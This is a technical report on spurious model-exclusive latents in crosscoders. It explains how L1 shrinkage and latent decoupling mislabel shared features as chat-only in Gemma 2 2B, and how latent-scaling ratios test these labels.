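# Spurious model-exclusive latents in crosscoders between dissimilar models

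## How a crosscoder sorts features into shared and model-exclusive

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internal activity of two neural networks. Researchers run both networks on the same text, record their activity, and train one dictionary of patterns to account for both recordings. Some entries in the dictionary describe both networks, while others seem to describe only one. The one-sided entries attract the most interest because they could show what one network has and the other lacks. But many of them are spurious, because the other network carries the same information in a different form and the training procedure hides the match.

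Comparing models this way is called model diffing, after the "diff" programmers use to see what changed between two versions of a file. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, the Anthropic research note that introduced the crosscoder. The hope was to review a new model's safety by looking at how it differs from a model already in use, instead of starting from nothing each time.

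### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it slightly based on the earlier text. A token's vector after a given layer is the model's activation at that token and layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much crosscoder research, each activation has 2,304 numbers. Most of these numbers have no obvious meaning on their own.

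Interpretability researchers mostly assume that models represent meaning as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equaled "man" minus "woman", as though a single direction separated male from female. On this view, an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each feature present, where a feature is anything the model represents. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests that the activation for the token "Canada" might be the sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

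The assumption is only partly true. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form (every feature is a direction) from a weak one (some are), and the strong form has counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, and the numbers they use for addition as a spiral. A dictionary of directions can at best approximate these shapes with several entries. The counterexamples don't refute the weak form, but evidence for it in one model does not guarantee that it holds in another with different training data or architecture. This caveat matters little when the two models are closely related, but more when they are not.

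Features also seem to outnumber dimensions by a wide margin. As *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out, their directions then cannot all stand at right angles, so they interfere with one another, and no simple change of axes will pull them apart. The standard remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a handful of them:

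$$\hat{h} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b$$

Here $h$ is the true activation and $\hat h$ the reconstruction. Each dictionary entry $j$ is a latent. The number $f_j \ge 0$ gives how strongly the latent fires on this token, $d_j$ is its decoder vector (the direction it adds to the reconstruction), and $b$ is a constant offset. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\, \|d_j\|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with every latent that fires and so keeps most of them inactive. It includes the length of the decoder vector because otherwise training could halve every $f_j$ and double every $d_j$, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

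A latent is an entry in a learned dictionary, and researchers hope it matches a feature, which is something in the model itself. They can't check this directly in a real language model because, as *Sparse but Wrong* notes, nobody has a list of the true features. A learned dictionary may not even be necessary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that one class of a model's own neurons gives as sparse a description as SAEs do. But neurons don't help much in comparing two unrelated models, because neuron 512 in one has no particular relation to neuron 512 in the other.

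### One activation, two decoder vectors

A crosscoder compares two models by learning a single dictionary for both from the start. Training an SAE on each model and then matching the latents works poorly. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) observe in *SharedSAE* that separately trained dictionaries can differ even on the same data, and that matching them afterwards recovers only partial correspondences.

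Call the models A and B and their activations on the same piece of text $h^A$ and $h^B$. The encoder looks at both and computes one activation value per latent:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^A \cdot h^A + e_j^B \cdot h^B + b_j\right)$$

where $e_j^A$ and $e_j^B$ are learned vectors and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then uses that one value twice, with a separate vector for each model:

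$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^A + b^A \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B + b^B$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that these equations describe an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations concatenated into one vector. $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$ can point in different directions and even have different numbers of entries. They are two halves of one latent because they switch on together. Lindsey and colleagues stress that a crosscoder matches features in two places by whether they are active on the same inputs, whereas earlier work matched them by direction.

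If both models represent Canada, but only one also does so on Canadian surnames, no single value of $f_j$ is right for both on those tokens. The dictionary therefore needs either an extra latent or a compromise value of $f_j$.

The loss is where the crosscoder departs from a plain SAE on long vectors:

$$\|h^A - \hat{h}^A\|^2 + \|h^B - \hat{h}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|\right)$$

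The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors, whereas a plain SAE would use the length of the combined vector, $\sqrt{\|d_j^A\|^2 + \|d_j^B\|^2}$. Suppose a latent's decoder vectors have length 1 for model A and 0.2 for model B. Under the sum, the penalty is 1.2 per unit of activation, and deleting the short vector lowers it by 0.2. Under the combined length, the penalty is about 1.02, and deleting the short vector lowers it by only 0.02. Deleting the short vector therefore reduces the penalty about ten times as much under the sum, which favors deletion as long as the reconstruction of model B does not suffer too much.

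Anthropic's researchers wanted this effect. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) write in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that summing the lengths separately encourages exclusive latents and that a joint length does not produce them. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the joint version balances sparsity and reconstruction error more efficiently, and recommend it for purposes other than finding model-specific latents. Exclusive latents therefore depend partly on the choice of penalty as well as on the models. The separate penalty can also remove model B's vector for a feature that model B has (complete shrinkage), and the loss is just as low when a shared feature is split into two exclusive latents, one for each model (latent decoupling). Later crosscoders often replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch.

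### Two scores for the same comparison

Researchers classify a standard crosscoder's latents as shared or exclusive only after training, by comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026). The classification depends entirely on these lengths, which are free to vary in a crosscoder. SAEs conventionally fix every decoder vector at length one, so its length carries no information.

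Two formulas for this relative decoder norm are in circulation. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the lengths by the larger one, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^A\| - \|d_j^B\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^A\|, \|d_j^B\|\right)}\right)$$

With the chat model as A and the base model as B, they label a latent base-only if it scores 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. Latents in the gaps get no label. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a simpler ratio, which they take from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues:

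$$R(j) = \frac{\|d_j^A\|}{\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|}$$

Take the latent with lengths 1 and 0.2 again. The difference is 0.8, the larger length is 1, and half of 1.8 is 0.9. The ratio is 1 divided by 1.2, or 0.83. A few more cases:

| Length in A | Length in B | Difference over maximum | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
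| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both scores depend only on the ratio of the two lengths, so they rank latents in the same order, but their thresholds are not interchangeable. A score of 0.9 means a fivefold difference in length on the first formula and a ninefold difference on the second. Anyone comparing counts of exclusive latents across papers has to check which formula each paper uses.

### The three peaks of 2024

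Lindsey and colleagues first tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. A base model has learned only to continue text, and fine-tuning is the shorter further training that turns it into an assistant. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of both models and plotted the relative decoder norms. The latents fell into three clear groups. The large group in the middle had decoder vectors of similar length in both models. The small groups at each end held between four and five thousand latents each, together about one per cent of the dictionary.

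The researchers read the outer groups as features that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. Some examples fit this reading, such as several base-only latents for conversations between a human and an assistant that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. In the shared group, a latent's two decoder vectors almost always pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggested that the latent meant the same thing in both models, although a few thousand latents had vectors that were poorly aligned or even opposed. The researchers acknowledged that they had cherry-picked the examples and that most of the exclusive latents were not readily interpretable, and they asked readers to treat the note like results presented at a lab meeting.

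The same month, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) published a replication on open models, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its instruction-tuned version, using 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat logs. About 81 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions recovered roughly 78 per cent of the variance in each model's activations. The latents again fell into three groups, and the shared latents' decoder vectors were again closely aligned. The two model-specific groups differed in size, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether Gemma or their training setup caused this.

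Kissane and colleagues inspected a base-specific latent that seemed to fire as the assistant begins its reply to an instruction, and a chat-specific latent that seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply. They suggested that fine-tuning perhaps has to delete and replace outdated representations like the base-specific one. Alternatively, both models may represent much the same moment in a conversation, and the crosscoder may have learned a separate latent for each model.

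In 2024, two teams found histograms of decoder norms with the same shape, but neither tested whether the latents at the edges corresponded to anything missing from the other model. It was natural to assume that they did, and the replication seemed to strengthen that reading. Minder and colleagues investigated the question in 2025 on the same pair of Gemma models.

### What "exclusive" can mean

The reasoning behind the decoder-norm test is sound in one direction. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) explains that if a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model, the crosscoder doesn't need it to reconstruct the base model's activations, so the concept's decoder vector for the base model should have zero length. In practice, researchers have tended to infer the converse, that a concept is missing from the base model if its decoder vector there is missing. Minder and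 colleagues ask whether this converse holds. To answer that, it helps to separate three claims that the word "exclusive" can cover.

"Model-exclusive" can mean that a latent has no decoder vector in the other model. This is a property of the crosscoder, and anyone can check it from the weights without running either model. Jiralerspong and Bricken use it as their strict definition, requiring a length of exactly zero. They add that standard crosscoders practically never meet this definition, so in practice people pick the latents that come closest.

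A model-exclusive latent can mean that the other model's activations contain no trace of what the latent captures, but the crosscoder may also have missed something that is there. Telling these cases apart requires examining the other model's activations directly. Suppose model A has a single direction for Canada, while model B has none but represents "country", "North America" and "maple leaf" separately. The crosscoder can give A its own Canada latent and reconstruct B's activations from the other three. The Canada latent then has no decoder vector in B, although B's activations on Canadian text contain most of the information.

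An exclusive latent can also mean that the other model lacks the concept, or the behaviour that goes with it. This is usually what an auditor wants to know, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, when they compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for the concept with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but they say this does not show that Llama is unaware of the concept. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that exclusive latents in general may reflect real differences in how two models process information or only superficial differences in how they represent it. Even when the activations really do differ, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now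 fires on different inputs, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

In this report, an exclusive latent is any latent labeled exclusive, whether or not the label is correct. It is spurious if its content is also present in the other model. The 2024 work used measurements of decoder vectors to draw conclusions about what fine-tuning had added or removed, and most of the later research on crosscoders is about when, if ever, that inference is safe.

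### Why unrelated models are the harder case

The step matters most for a model trained from scratch. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that ordinary evaluations detect only what their designers thought to measure. A newly trained model may have behaviors that nobody thought to test for, and comparing it with a familiar model could reveal them. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the comparison has to work across architectures, because new releases often have new ones and a method that handles only fine-tunes would miss them. Lindsey and colleagues, who had the same aim from the start, trained one crosscoder across ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. They found that the middle layers of the smallest model shared relatively little with those of the larger two, which they took as a sign that new kinds of representation emerge with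 scale. But if labels of exclusivity are unreliable, an auditor may spend days on latents that mark no real difference, or report a worrying feature as new when the older model already had it.

Sorting features is easier when one model is fine-tuned from the other. The two models have the same width, the same layers and usually the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and leaves most of its directions roughly where they were, which is why checking that shared decoder vectors point the same way made sense for Claude and for Gemma. An independent pair, two models trained separately from scratch, lacks these advantages. Ognev and colleagues list differences in hidden width, architecture, tokenization and activation scale, and note that researchers still dispute how far separately trained models converge on similar representations.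 It may not even be clear which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of the other. The two models' coordinates are unrelated, so the angle between their decoder vectors is meaningless, and if the widths differ it is undefined. Decoder norms are still defined, and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses them to apply the difference-over-maximum score to two small models trained from scratch. But the norm is sensitive to scale. If one model's activations are twice as long as the other's, a perfectly shared feature scores 0.75, well outside the band that Minder and colleagues call shared. They saw a mild version of this even in Gemma, where the chat model's larger activations pushed the whole histogram to one side. Rescaling both models' activations to the same average length removes the overall shift, but a feature that one model then carries at a fifth of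 the other's strength still scores 0.9 and is labeled exclusive.

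## Gemma 2 2B with an L1 penalty: shared features labelled as chat-only

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) checked chat-only latents against the base model's activations in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*. This was an earlier version of their paper on sparsity artifacts. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the output of layer 13 of 26 in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Training made two passes over 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chat logs. They set the weight of the L1 penalty so that about 100 latents fired per token. On held-out text, the crosscoder's reconstructions recovered 83.6 per cent of the variance in the base model's activations and 84.9 per cent in the chat model's.

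The team used the relative decoder norm to label 53,569 latents as shared, 3,176 as chat-only and 1,437 as base-only, leaving 15,546 unlabelled. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that most of the chat-only latents seemed to be noise, although the 2024 interpretation would count them all as features added by fine-tuning. The team then examined the loss and found two ways it can produce a chat-only latent for a feature that both models have.

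### Complete shrinkage

Take a feature that both models represent in the same direction, with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Give it one latent, fix that latent's activation at 1, and set the penalty weight to 1. (Fixing the activation costs nothing here, because only the product of activation and decoder length matters to the loss.) If no other latent interferes, the loss splits into one expression per model:

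$$(a - d)^2 + d$$

Here $a$ is the feature's true strength in that model and $d$ is the length of the latent's decoder vector. The slope is zero when $-2(a-d) + 1 = 0$, and a length can't be negative, so the minimum lies at

$$d = \max(0,\; a - 0.5)$$

The chat vector ends up with length 1.5 instead of 2, and the base vector with length zero. A base vector of length 0.4 would reconstruct the base activation perfectly, but it would add 0.4 to the penalty and remove only 0.16 of squared error. Shorter vectors are also worse than zero, because the base model's squared error plus penalty is $0.16 + 0.2d + d^2$ at length $d$, which increases as $d$ rises from zero. Training therefore shrinks the base vector to zero, which makes the relative decoder norm exactly 1. The latent gets the chat-only label although the base model has the feature. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

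This effect of L1 penalties was already known. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived the same rule for an ordinary SAE, in which the learned activation equals the true strength minus a constant, and a feature weaker than the constant disappears. They compare this to the well-known effect in the Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty. In the SAEs they trained on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, reconstructions averaged less than 90 per cent of the length of the real activations in every layer but the last. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) treat shrinkage as one of several biases of the L1 penalty, and their alternative SAE separates choosing which directions to use from estimating their size.

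In an SAE, shrinkage mostly makes some numbers too small. A crosscoder subtracts the constant from two lengths, which researchers then compare to decide what fine-tuning did. Subtracting the same amount from both makes the weaker one look too weak relative to the stronger one. The table gives the difference-over-maximum score with and without the penalty, for a chat strength of 2 and varying base strengths.

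| Strength in base model | Score from true strengths | Base decoder length after penalty | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |

The feature with strength 0.4 would have been a borderline case anyway. The one with strength 0.8 is a clearer mistake, because the base model represents it at 40 per cent of the chat model's strength and its latent should have no label. The penalty distorts the scores of weak features most. If a feature has strength 0.9 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, its true score is 0.72, but the penalty shrinks the lengths to 0.4 and 0, which gives a score of 1. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* says complete shrinkage can happen when a concept is only slightly more important in the chat model. By this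 arithmetic, that is true only if both strengths are close to the cut-off.

The base vector can also go to zero for a feature that is equally strong in both models but appears on different tokens. The result depends on the feature's average strength in the base model over the tokens where the latent fires, weighted by the latent's activation. If the strength is 1 in both models, but the base model has the feature on only 40 per cent of those tokens, the average is 0.4 and the base vector again goes to zero, unless another latent fires on those tokens instead.

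The cut-off of 0.5 applies only to this simplified loss. Minder and colleagues write their loss with the length of the reconstruction error instead of its square, and a penalty weight of about 0.041. Under that loss, the cut-off on a given token is roughly 8 per cent of the length of the model's whole reconstruction error, so a weak feature is more likely to fall below it on text that the crosscoder reconstructs badly. Under either loss, whatever the penalty removes from the base decoder remains in the base model's reconstruction error, so we can check for it there in a later test.

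### Latent decoupling

The other fault arises even when no feature is too weak to survive. Minder and colleagues start from a single shared latent that fires with activation $\alpha$ and has decoder vectors $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$. Replace it with two latents that both fire with activation $\alpha$. One keeps $d^{\text{base}}$ and has a zero vector for the chat model, and the other keeps $d^{\text{chat}}$ and has a zero vector for the base model. The reconstructions are identical, and so is the penalty:

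$$\alpha\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right) = \alpha\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + 0\right) + \alpha\left(0 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is 3 and both vectors have length 1, the penalty is 6 whether the dictionary describes one feature that both models share or two features that each belong to one model. The loss does not distinguish between these two dictionaries.

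Lindsey and colleagues had noted that in their crosscoders across layers, the penalty approximates a count of pairs, each made up of a latent and a layer in which that latent is active. This accounts for the tie, because with two models in place of layers, a shared latent makes two pairs, and so do two exclusive latents. The tie is a side effect of summing the lengths of the two vectors separately. Had Anthropic instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, the penalty would be about 4.2 for the shared latent and 6 for the two exclusive latents, and training would favor the shared one.

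In a more realistic case, the two models use a feature on overlapping but different text. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, and it is active with strength 1 in both models on ten tokens, in the chat model alone on another five, and in the base model alone on five more. An accurate dictionary would have one shared latent for the ten common tokens and one exclusive latent for each set of five. If each decoder vector has length 1, the shared latent adds 20 to the penalty and each exclusive latent adds 5, for a total of 30.

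Two latents can do the same job. A chat-only latent fires on all fifteen of the chat model's tokens, a base-only latent fires on all fifteen of the base model's, and the penalty is again 15 plus 15. The chat-only label is then right on five tokens and wrong on the other ten. Using two latents also frees a dictionary entry for another feature, so a crosscoder with a limited dictionary may well learn this version. Its latents fire 30 times in total, compared with 20 in the other version, but the L1 penalty does not depend on that number. Minder and colleagues call this fault latent decoupling. It can also occur when several latents together reconstruct the base model's version, as in the earlier example of Canada.

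The simplest form of decoupling produces a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that point in the same direction. The team compared the chat vector of each chat-only latent with the base vector of each base-only latent and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means an identical direction. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions almost always have a similarity close to zero, so chance does not explain these matches.

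They then checked whether the two latents in each pair fire together. Among tokens where at least one fired strongly, above 70 per cent of the pair's maximum, they calculated the share where the other stayed below 30 per cent. This share is 0 for latents that always fire strongly together and 1 for latents that never do. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different text, and some of these almost never fired together. The other pairs overlapped a good deal.

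The overlapping pairs are examples of latent decoupling as the theory describes it. The pairs that never fire together are harder to classify. The base model has the direction, so fine-tuning did not create it, but the chat model uses it on text where the base model does not. An auditor would be wrong to treat such a latent as a new concept, but would miss a real change in use by ignoring it.

Even if every pair were a clear case, the pairs could account for at most 109 of the 3,176 chat-only latents, or 3.4 per cent. Searching for twins also misses features that the base decoder rebuilds from several latents and features that the penalty has removed from the base decoder. To detect those features, the team needed to test for the latent directly in the base model.

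### How latent scaling works

The test builds on a repair that Wright and Sharkey tried on SAEs. They gave each latent of a trained SAE one extra multiplier and fitted the multipliers without any sparsity penalty, which undid part of the shrinkage and reduced reconstruction error by about 6 per cent. Minder and colleagues use the same kind of multiplier as a measurement. They take a latent's activations $f_j$ and its chat decoder vector $d_j$, and find the number $\beta$ that makes the scaled latent fit a set of target vectors $y_i$, one per token, as closely as possible:

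$$\beta_j = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j - y_i\right\|^2$$

This is a least-squares problem with a single unknown, and its solution is

$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\left(d_j \cdot y_i\right)}{\|d_j\|^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The dot product $d_j \cdot y_i$ measures how much of the latent's direction the target contains on token $i$. Multiplying by $f_j(x_i)$ gives more weight to tokens where the latent fires strongly and none to tokens where it does not fire. The denominator scales $\beta$ to equal 1 when the target contains exactly what the latent contributes.

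In a simple case, the latent is either on or off, and the target contains the feature with strength $\alpha$ or not at all. Then, for a decoder vector of length 1,

$$\beta_j = \alpha \times P(\text{feature present in target} \mid \text{latent active})$$

To compare the models, calculate $\beta$ once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model, and divide:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

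A ratio near 0 means the base model has almost no activation along that direction when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means both models have the same amount. The length of the decoder vector cancels out, so it doesn't matter that the penalty has shortened the chat vector too.

When the targets are the full activations, the ratio measures how strongly the feature is present in the base model, but not how the crosscoder missed it. Minder and colleagues therefore also calculate the ratio for two other sets of targets.

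The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, detects complete shrinkage. Its target is what remains of a model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents:

$$y_i = h(x_i) - \sum_{k \neq j} f_k(x_i)\, d_k - b$$

In the chat model, the latent's own contribution is still present, so $\beta$ should be about 1. In the base model, nothing should remain if the feature is new, but if the feature is shared and its decoder vector was deleted or shortened, part of it is left unexplained. For example, the feature with strengths 2 and 0.8 in the table above was labelled chat-only because its score was 0.90. Its chat decoder vector has length 1.5, so $\beta$ is $0.8/1.5 = 0.53$ for the base model and $2/1.5 = 1.33$ for the chat model. The ratio is 0.4, which is the true ratio of the strengths.

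The error ratio does not detect decoupling. If other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model, subtracting them removes the feature, and the ratio is close to 0. The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, therefore uses the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two models as targets. In the twenty-token example, the chat-only latent fires on fifteen tokens, and the base reconstruction contains the concept on ten of them, so the reconstruction ratio is 10/15, or 0.67.

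| Idealized case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| New in the chat model, no interference | 0 | 0 |
| Strengths 2 and 0.8, shortened by the penalty | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Decoupled, common to both models on 10 of 15 tokens | 0 | 0.67 |
| Equally present, with one shared latent | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. An error ratio of 0.2 corresponds to a fivefold difference in strength, as does a relative decoder norm of 0.9. The error test therefore applies much the same standard as the original label, but to strengths that the penalty hasn't distorted. To calibrate the reconstruction ratio, they also calculated it for shared latents. A chat-only latent whose ratio falls among those of the shared latents probably has a close counterpart in the base reconstruction.

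### Why a ratio can mislead

A truly new feature will rarely score zero, because feature directions overlap and features that occur on the same tokens contribute to each other's measurements. Suppose fine-tuning creates a feature of strength 1 for questions about the model itself. Both models also have an older feature for personal questions in general, whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the new one. If the older feature has strength 2 on the relevant tokens, it contributes 0.6 along the new direction in both models. The base model's $\beta$ is then 0.6 and the chat model's is 1.6, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.38 even though the base model lacks the new feature. If the older feature had strength 4, the ratio would be 0.55 and the new feature would fail the test.

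The team expected this and attributed it to interactions between latents, which is one reason for the looser limit of 0.5. The error ratio is less affected because subtracting the other latents removes most of the old feature. A little of each feature stays in the error because the L1 penalty shrinks every latent.

A low ratio can also mislead, because the coefficient measures only what lies along the chat decoder vector. If the base model represented the same information in another direction, its coefficient would be close to zero. This is a minor concern for Gemma, because the two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9 in 90 per cent of this crosscoder's shared latents, so fine-tuning seems to have left most directions in place. For two models with unrelated coordinates, the dot product is meaningless unless one model's activations are first mapped into the other's coordinates.

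The coefficient also mixes strength with frequency. The ratio is 0.5 for a feature that the base model represents at half strength on every relevant token, and also for one that it represents at full strength on half of them. Fine-tuning has amplified the first feature and extended the use of the second to more tokens.

A coefficient could also be fairly large even though the latent explains very little of the target. Minder and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much the scaled latent reduced the squared error in each model. The ratio of the two reductions correlated strongly with $\nu$, so $\nu$ does track how much a latent helps to explain each model.

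### How many chat-only latents fail

The team calculated both ratios for the chat-only latents on 50 million tokens of web and chat text. They excluded latents with negative coefficients for the base model (46 in the reconstruction test and one in the error test), which they suspect are artifacts of interactions between latents. Error ratios reached about 0.5, far above the zero expected of a new feature, so complete shrinkage happens in practice. On the reconstruction ratio, 18 per cent of the chat-only latents fell within the range of the middle 95 per cent of shared latents, and 3.5 per cent fell within the range of the middle half.

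A fixed threshold gives a much higher figure. In a comparison of several pairs of models, Minder and colleagues count a latent as falsely exclusive if it has a ratio above 0.6. By that measure, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents, or 67 per cent, are falsely exclusive. The error ratios mostly stay below 0.6, so these latents must exceed the threshold on the reconstruction ratio.

The 18 and 67 per cent answer different questions. The lower figure covers latents that are about as present in the base reconstruction as an ordinary shared latent. The higher one adds those that are partly present, more than a new feature should be but less than a typical shared one. The number of latents with both ratios below a given limit shows how large this middle group is:

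| Limit for both ratios | Chat-only latents below it | Share of 3,176 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 201 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 982 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 94% |

For 87 per cent of the latents, the larger of the two ratios lies between 0.4 and 0.8. There is no natural gap between real exclusive latents and spurious ones, so any single percentage for either group depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Some of the latents in the middle may also be new features with leakage from old ones. Still, the ratios don't support the separation seen in the histogram of decoder norms, which had put all 3,176 latents in their own peak at the far end. As *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports, most of the latents are present in both models with different intensities.

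Few chat-only latents pass the stricter test for being chat-specific. When they are ranked by error ratio from lowest to highest, the 404th has a ratio of 0.197, so only about 400 of them, or 13 per cent, can be below the limit of 0.2. The 404th latent, which fires on ethically complex questions, still fails the test because its reconstruction ratio is 0.59.

A stricter limit on the decoder norm wouldn't find the good ones. When the team took the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios and looked up their relative decoder norms, the two rankings had little to do with each other. They also list some interpretable latents from the L1 crosscoder, and four of these have low values on both ratios:

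| What the latent fires on | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Relative decoder norm | Rank by decoder norm (of 3,176) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that the model needs to reinterpret or clarify | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.903 | 3,143 |
| Requests for information the model doesn't have | 0.043 | 0.243 | 0.945 | 2,598 |
| Questions about Gemma itself or its opinions | 0.055 | 0.276 | 0.940 | 2,686 |
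| Broad questions, more than narrow ones | 0.076 | 0.264 | 0.947 | 2,558 |

All four are in the bottom fifth by decoder norm, so a higher threshold would discard them among the first. This may be because a score near 1 requires a base vector of almost no length, and the penalty shrinks the vectors of weak shared features to almost nothing. An extreme score in this crosscoder is therefore poor evidence that a latent is genuinely chat-only.

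Chat-only latents that fire more often tend to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Frequency correlates less strongly with the reconstruction ratio, at 0.46. Wright and Sharkey found something similar in SAEs. Their formula has no term for frequency, but in practice the features that fired often and weakly needed the most rescaling. They did not fully explain this, and the one-feature derivation of shrinkage doesn't account for it either, so the effect involves more than subtracting a constant.

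Most of the latents that do well on both ratios fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that open and close each turn of a chat. For the four latents in the table, between 72 and 93 per cent of activations fall on such tokens. Fine-tuning could plausibly add new features there, but the base model has presumably seen little of these markers in training. It may represent that a question concerns an AI system a few tokens earlier, rather than at the marker where the chat model does. Only the location would then be exclusive to the chat model. Latent scaling cannot check this, because it compares the two models only on tokens where the latent fires.

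Minder and colleagues focused on the chat-only latents and did not report the corresponding test for the 1,437 base-only latents, which would use the base decoder vector as the template. The penalty treats both models the same way, so there is no reason to trust the base-only label more than the chat-only one. At least some of the base-only latents are twins of chat-only latents.

### The same test on an older crosscoder

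A flaw in one training run could have caused these results, so the team also applied latent scaling to a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently and published in 2024. They had used fewer than a quarter as many latents and trained without Gemma's chat template. Under the decoder-norm bands of Minder and colleagues, 14,652 of its latents are shared, 265 are chat-only, 98 are base-only and 1,369 have no label.

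The results were close to those from the new crosscoder. On the reconstruction ratio, 17.7 per cent of the chat-only latents fell within the range of the middle 95 per cent of shared latents, compared with 18 per cent in the new crosscoder, and 1.1 per cent fell within the range of the middle half. The error ratios were even higher, which points to more complete shrinkage. Some chat-only latents were clearly separate from the shared ones, so the 2024 replication had probably found some real differences along with the artifacts. It had fewer chat-only latents, perhaps because its dictionary was smaller and because so many of the new crosscoder's latents depend on template tokens that were absent from the older one's training data.

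The two crosscoders agree, so the result is not an accident of training, but it could still be specific to Gemma because both use the same two models and the same layer. The team also trained L1 crosscoders on four other fine-tuned pairs, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and between 49.5 and 98.3 per cent of the exclusive latents in each pair were false by the 0.6 threshold. The two highest rates came from models with narrow fine-tuning, one on medical text and one on reasoning problems, which presumably added less new material to find. *Delta-Crosscoder*, which deals with narrow fine-tuning, gives shrinkage and decoupling as its reasons for using BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty.

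## Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK: what the new sparsity rule repaired

Shrinkage and decoupling both come from the L1 penalty, so Minder and colleagues trained a second crosscoder without it. They kept the models, layer, training text and dictionary size, and again aimed for about 100 active latents per token. The main change was the rule that limits how many latents fire, though they also had to start the decoder vectors at length 1 instead of 0.05 to get training to converge. The new crosscoder recovered 88.1 per cent of the variance in the base model's activations and 87.0 per cent in the chat model's, a few points more than the old one.

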